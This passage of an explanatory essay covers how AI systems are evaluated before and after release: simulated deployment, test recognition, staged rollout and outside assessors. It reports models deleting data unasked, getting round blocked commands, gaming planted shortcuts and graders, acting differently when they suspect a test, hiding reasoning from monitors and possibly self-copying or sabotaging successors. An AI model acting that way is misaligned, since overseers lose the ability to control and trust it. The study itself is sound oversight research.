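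OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. When the agent tries to open a file, the second model generates the response. It can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 42%.

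This shows only that one judge couldn't tell the two apart. The agent could still cause different harm in each. The GPT-5.6 system card provides more direct evidence. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's sessions.

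Companies that build products on language models have also tried simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before they affected any customers. The simulated tools return made-up data, so a test can't show whether the bank's real systems would have handled the request correctly. Nubank uses the simulation to discard weak versions, but still uses results with live customers to decide what to deploy.

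Simulations can also reveal misbehaviour that targeted tests miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one targeted test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of attempts. In another, it attacked a forbidden shortcut that the testers had planted in 55.4% of attempts. Astra did neither. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, though it received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The targeted tests alone could have suggested that the problem had disappeared, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way.

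### What outsiders can do with public chats

Academics and safety institutes usually can't see users' private conversations with a company's models, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT's models.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. These forecasts are useful for a rough picture but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

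*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, even though nobody had that fault in mind when collecting them. The estimates were much worse for faults connected with tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. This is to be expected, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages.

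Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0. It roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

The method also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical. Petri generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that everyday faults predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect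 everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

An OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with a different judge and got nearly the same order, but that judge was also from OpenAI, so the result doesn't rule out this bias. No one has shown that WildChat predicts how other companies' models behave in real use. Those companies would have to compare it with their own private data, or let outside assessors do it.

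### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will be too reassuring.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, searched its chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for safety, and searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

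| | Real use | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|
| Says the transcript is a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions a safety test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) |
| Reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

In simulated deployment, the model labelled 5.1% of transcripts as tests, and the other two rates were within 2.6 times those in real use. The purpose-built tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying it out or asking for help with schoolwork.

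Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise when prompted, so it probably gives an upper limit on the model's awareness of being tested in ordinary use. Unprompted remarks give a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The actual level may be anywhere between the two, and for safety tests that range is wide.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the direct method on 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark built with the UK AI Security Institute. Each model read a mix of test and real transcripts and answered several questions about where they came from. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The real transcripts come from public sources, so the figures might differ for a company's own conversations.

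Li and colleagues also found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. Regenerating the last reply, or even the last nine messages, didn't remove this effect, because traces of the original model remained earlier in the conversation. This is probably a small problem when OpenAI replays conversations from one GPT-5 model with the next, but it could matter more for an outsider who replays old ChatGPT conversations with another company's model.

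### Whether awareness changes behaviour

None of these measurements shows that a model acts differently when it suspects a test, because the model might have behaved the same way without that suspicion.

Researchers can look for a change in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. In Williams and colleagues' study, an automated monitor flagged thoughts about being tested as influencing decisions more often in safety tests than in simulated deployment. This evidence depends on the chain of thought, which may omit the real reason for a decision.

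Another approach is to make the same test look more realistic and see whether behaviour gets worse. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. The model under test helped to criticise and rewrite each step of the scenario until it looked more like real use. The four models tested then found it harder to distinguish the tests from real conversations, though they usually still could.

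Worrying behaviour became more common in three of the models and less common in the fourth, GPT-5.5. The rewriting had also changed the situations the models faced. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it could reach nobody else. The more realistic scenarios didn't create that situation. They also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones that arose gradually in routine work, and some Claude models went along with these more readily. The results show that realism affects what a test finds, but they don't isolate the effect of the models' awareness of being tested. They therefore don't establish that three models had been hiding bad behaviour or that GPT-5.5 had been exaggerating it.

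Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers kept the safety tests the same but strengthened or suppressed the models' internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour changed. Altering those signals could have side effects too, but these studies are still the cleanest evidence that awareness of being tested can affect results. They don't show how much it distorts any particular test.

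According to a reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, even in real use. Agents may also be most likely to cut corners at these moments, so they deserve more attention than their small share of conversations would suggest.

### Faults that a simulation can miss

Very rare harms are unlikely to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a practical limit of about one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 50 times a week. Researchers could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, but they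 would need to know which ones are risky.

Old conversations also can't contain uses that only become possible with the new model. For example, people who learn that a model can manage their finances will start giving it their account details, and no earlier conversation will show what happens next. The GPT-5.4 test involved fairly similar models released within months of each other, so it provides little evidence about larger jumps in abilities.

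The simulation also doesn't fully capture deliberate misuse, because it generates one reply and stops, while someone trying to get dangerous instructions will read each refusal and try a new approach. The stored attacks were aimed at the old model's weaknesses, so finding the new model's takes people or programs that attack it directly and adapt to its answers.

Long agentic tasks have a similar problem because the model that imitates the tools relies partly on the original session, which becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from it. An agent that works for days may make hundreds of choices that the old one never faced. OpenAI tried simulating several turns of ordinary chat and found no meaningful improvement, but small deviations are more likely to accumulate in a long coding task.

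The same automated grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate used to check it. Suppose a fault occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of the cases. The forecast and the observed rate would both be 20 per 100,000. Their ratio would be 1, which counts as a perfect forecast, even though the true rate is twice as high.

This could affect the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the grader looks for misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the 53% fall in serious flags may therefore have occurred because the grader detected less of the misbehaviour. OpenAI could check this by grading both models again on their actions alone. If Astra's advantage shrank, the grader had probably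 been missing some of its misbehaviour.

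## Which tests before release can expose each kind of discrepancy

Discrepancies between retrospective and live results come in about ten kinds, and each has a test that is fairly easy to run and would give at least some warning. No single test covers them all. Replaying old conversations, for example, can show that a new model makes false claims about its tools, but not that nurses will ignore its advice.

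| Kind of discrepancy | Example | Error in the retrospective result | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Kidney ultrasound model given a new file format | Usually too good | Run the system unseen on a week of live data |
| Rarity | Gut-infection alert with 37 false alarms per real one | Too good, if true cases are rarer in use | Recalculate with the local rate |
| Information timing | First Epic sepsis model | Too good | Rescore old records, counting only predictions made before staff acted |
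| Selective labels | New York bail simulation | Either way | Compare lenient and strict decision-makers in the old files |
| Users' questions | British chatbot experiment | Too good | Collect about 100 messages from real users |
| Uptake | AI stethoscope in general practices | Too good | Count how often staff use it in a pilot lasting several weeks |
| Proxy outcomes | Graded care plans in Nigeria | Usually too good | Check the proxy against a harder outcome in a small sample |
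| Reactions of those judged | Recorded job interviews | Usually too good | Send two versions of the invitation to a few hundred applicants at random |
| Predictions that change outcomes | Simulated cancer centre | Either way | Hide the output in a random share of cases |
| Evaluation awareness | GPT-5.5 in more realistic tests | Either way | Make the same scenario look real and change nothing else |

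Evaluations can understate how good a system is, so a developer who checks only for overstatement will sometimes reject a good one. An alert that prevents kidney failures looks less accurate once doctors act on it, because some of the failures it predicts no longer happen. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour when its tests became more realistic.

Evaluators can run five of these tests without showing anyone the system's output. The arithmetic on rarity takes a minute and rescoring old records might take a few days, so there is little reason to skip either. The tests for users' questions, uptake, proxies, applicants' reactions and changed outcomes take longer because they depend on what people do.

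A hospital learns much more when a tool fails an inexpensive test than when it passes one. If staff open the tool in 5% of cases during a pilot, it can't help many patients, and the hospital can end the evaluation. If they open it in 70% of cases, the hospital learns only that low uptake probably won't be the reason if the tool fails. Even that conclusion may be premature, since doctors' use of the emergency advice tool SHAKED fell by more than half within four weeks.

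The table leaves out some slower and less visible problems. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort their deployment cases partly by proxy problems, but they also describe "temporal collapse", mistaking what people can do with AI today for a lasting ability. For example, students may finish their exercises with a chatbot but learn less, which testing them without it some weeks later would show. Their other category is "distributional concealment", in which a good average hides bad results for some groups. Evaluators can break the results down by group, but the confidence interval for a group that makes up a tenth of a trial is about three times as wide as for the whole trial.

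They illustrate their four-stage method with a hypothetical company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of benchmark problems and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. Before buying, the company would list everyone affected, including junior engineers, security engineers and the software's users. It would then decide what each group should be able to do better, work out how the assistant might change that, and measure it over time. The full process would be expensive, but listing the people affected would cost almost nothing.

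### Benchmarks as a filter

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should use benchmarks only to find candidate models, never to justify deploying one. Its evidence is that a good score on old data has often been followed by failure in the clinic, and that some systems which benchmarks rated as mediocre have helped patients. It calls for more prospective studies and for policies that reward evaluation in real clinical work.

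The proposed benchmark filter needs a low bar, because a strict one would have rejected modest systems that went on to succeed. For example, a hospital choosing by AUROC would have rejected the Epic Deterioration Index, which may have helped RWJBarnabas save many lives.

In an invented example, model A names the right condition in 95% of benchmark cases and model B in 93%. A's users keep half of its correct suggestions, while B's keep 60% because its answers are clearer. People are then right 47.5% of the time with A and about 56% with B, so choosing between the two takes an experiment with users. The benchmark is enough to reject a third model that scores 40%, because it could not match A or B even if its users kept every correct suggestion.

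### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose a procedure to follow between benchmarking and deployment. It starts with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that a benchmark's designers fill in once. The card records who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, and whether the model gets a single message or a conversation. It also records whether the model's answer counts as the final decision and what outcome the score measures.

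Anyone considering deploying a model then notes whether each assumption holds in their own setting. Raman and colleagues fill in a card for the doctors' cases in the British chatbot experiment, and four of its five assumptions fail while one holds partially. For example, seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience wrote or reviewed the cases, whereas patients would write their own messages.

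The rest of the procedure, which they call staged evaluation, has five steps:

1. Compare the card with the intended use.
2. Collect data on the differences that conversations can reveal, such as how real users phrase their questions.
3. Measure how far the score falls, and improve the model until the fall is small.
4. Rank the remaining assumptions, which concern what people do with the answers, and look for published evidence on each.
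5. Run a behavioural experiment or a randomised trial on the important ones that lack evidence.

Raman and colleagues argue that this doesn't cost too much because the early tests need only a few samples from real use. By the formula given earlier, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83% takes about 100 cases of each kind, and detecting a fall to 90% takes about 430. Those numbers are more than a few, but the tests are still cheap.

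They also suggest changing the product to make an assumption true, for instance by adding reminders so that people follow the model's advice. This helps only if the advice is good. The models in the British experiment often chose the wrong course of action, so reminders would also have led people to follow a lot of bad advice.

The procedure's final step has a more serious weakness. Raman and colleagues consider a model safe to deploy once it performs about as well in use as it did in the evaluation. But a model can perform exactly as predicted and still leave people worse off than a web search would, so the last experiment needs a control group without the model.

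A card also can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed, for example that ultrasound images will arrive as JPEGs. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the cards. They also treat coding benchmarks as representative of real use because developers can run code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). This looks mistaken, since project maintainers accepted far fewer AI-written patches than passed the automated tests.

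### One model through five stages

Some faults will appear only in use, so a fuller sequence of tests continues after release. Suppose a company wants to put a new model into a chat assistant with 100 million users, but worries that the new model might tell people with urgent symptoms to wait. The current model does this in 20 of every 100,000 conversations.

1. **Replay.** Both models write the next reply in the same 400,000 old conversations. The current model gives the dangerous advice about 80 times. The company stops if the new model gives it at least 25 times more than that, which chance alone would rarely produce. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of catching a true increase of half.
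2. **Silent running.** The new model answers live messages, but users see only the current model's replies. The hidden model's tools can read information but not change anything, since otherwise it might send a second copy of someone's email. The company stops if a serious fault is clearly more than 1.5 times as common as the replay predicted, because the replay has then missed something about the real product.
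3. **User experiment.** Volunteers act out cases and decide how urgently to seek care, using the new model, the current model or whatever they would normally use. The company stops unless it can rule out that people do more than 5 percentage points worse with the new model than with their usual methods.
4. **Limited release.** A random 1% of users get the new model for two weeks. The company withdraws it if harm is clearly more common among them than among other users, or if reviewers confirm a single case of a kind that the company listed beforehand as intolerable. Otherwise it extends the release to 10% of users, and then to everyone.
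5. **Monitoring.** A random 1% of users keep the old model for three more months. The company restores the old model for everyone if those users turn out to be clearly safer, or if the new model's faults rise well above the forecast.

The user experiment would need roughly 1,550 answers per group if about 44% of answers are correct, as with the chatbots in the British experiment. At that experiment's rate of pay, participants would cost less than £6,000 in total.

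Keeping some users on the old model solves a common problem in monitoring, which is separating the new model's effects from those of outside events. If reports of dangerous advice double in January, the cause could be the new model or a flu epidemic, but an epidemic would affect users of both models.

The company should write these rules before it sees any results, and someone outside the product team should decide whether to restart after a stop. OpenAI had no rule for how much its testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update should count, and it gave more weight to the good figures.

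Using many rules also makes false alarms more likely. The replay rule has about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for one fault, so with 20 faults, each with its own rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The company could replay a second set of conversations and stop the release only if the same fault fails both times, which would cut the chance of any false alarm to around 1%. But the chance of catching a real 50% increase in a fault would fall from 80% to about 65%, so one failure should be enough for the most dangerous faults.

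A limited release can miss rare harms. If none of the first million users suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, it would affect 300 people once all 100 million users have the model.

### Reviews inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by staff and external release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and it keeps models in sandboxes during research. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training runs offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These stopping rules are for containment, and a rule based on whether users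 do better would also need a comparison group.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on those failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

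Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. The model was then used for several weeks without a serious breach, which is better evidence, though there were few users and OpenAI was watching them closely.

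In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

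### Outside assessors

A company's own reviewers may share its blind spots, and their employer wants to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore started letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their published conclusions.

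A developer can still remove evidence from an outside assessment. When Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment of its research, METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implied.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November 2026. Three of them will examine questions close to the discrepancies in the table:

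- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will check whether training, tests or internal use show signs of this and whether OpenAI could detect it.

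The remaining assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, but OpenAI decides what further access to allow and may redact non-public information. Transluce will give an unredacted version of the report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

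Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months and gives them the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Apollo has already used that right. Its head of research says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

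Mowshowitz is right about the terms, but the pilots could still be useful. If METR finds a serious failure that OpenAI's monitors missed, the finding is informative even though METR saw only one training run. If METR finds no such failure, the limited access makes the result much harder to interpret.

### Duties after release

Outside testing is mostly voluntary in the United States. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test frontier models from xAI, Google and Microsoft before release, as well as earlier arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The roadmap also recommends testing throughout a system's life.

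The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds monitoring after release. It also sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. In a published governance framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the Code.

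Incident reports alone can't show whether a model made harm more common. Forty reports of bad medical advice might mean the model is dangerous, or only that hundreds of millions of people use it. A company could satisfy the duty to report without comparing its users with people who don't use the model.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, require developers to collect performance data throughout a system's life. These data should reveal some kinds of decline, but accuracy can also fall because people acted on the predictions.

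### Objections to testing frontier models this way

Developers replace models so quickly that a trial's results may apply to a model few people still use. Replay and silent running take much less time, and a randomised limited release need take no longer than an ordinary gradual one. Some findings also still apply after a model is replaced, because people's habits change more slowly than the software. Raman and colleagues propose a database of trials and behavioural experiments so that developers can reuse such findings.

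Earlier findings about a user habit can't be reused when the new model changes that habit. If the model asks good follow-up questions, the British evidence about what people leave out of their first message becomes much less relevant. A developer can't be sure which findings still apply without repeating some of the experiments.

Models that are better at conversation may close much of the gap, but only another experiment with users would show whether they do. Raman and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need proper evaluation however capable the model is.

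**Developers can't rely on trial and error to prevent severe harms.** Limited release works for harms that a company can notice and reverse, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, withdrawing it two weeks later won't stop the epidemic. Developers therefore must address these risks before any release, by testing dangerous abilities on harmless substitute tasks and showing that their safeguards hold.

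This answer is incomplete because a harmless task is itself a proxy for the dangerous one, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Active Site's laboratory trial was inconclusive even after eight weeks. When tests leave that much doubt about a catastrophic harm, the sequence should stop before the limited release, and a company that continues is relying on its judgement rather than on the tests.

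**Internal use is already deployment.** Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while staff are using the model, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and an outsider can't assess those by testing the model alone.

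Developers can move the first review earlier, as OpenAI has done by requiring one before staff use. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day interval before it can use newly trained frontier models for research. Two weeks is enough for replay and automated tests, but short for an experiment with people. Earlier reviews also can't cover what happens during training, when developers have to rely on containment. Outsiders may never learn how well the reviews work, because Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models.

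Limited release can expose people to a new model without their consent, since users in an A/B test often don't know that they are in one. A company could reply that if it gave everyone the new model at once, more people would be exposed and the company would learn less. It seems odd to require consent for testing a model on 1% of users when nobody requires it for a release to all of them.

This justifies a limited release only if the company would otherwise have been right to release the model to everyone. If it has serious doubts, it should ask for volunteers and assign them at random to the old or new model. Volunteers may be more skilled or more cautious than other users, so the results may not apply to everyone. Volunteers also cannot consent for other people, such as a colleague whose files an agent deletes. If an agent can act on other people's property, the company would need to restrict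 the model during the limited release, and it would then learn less about what happens without those restrictions.
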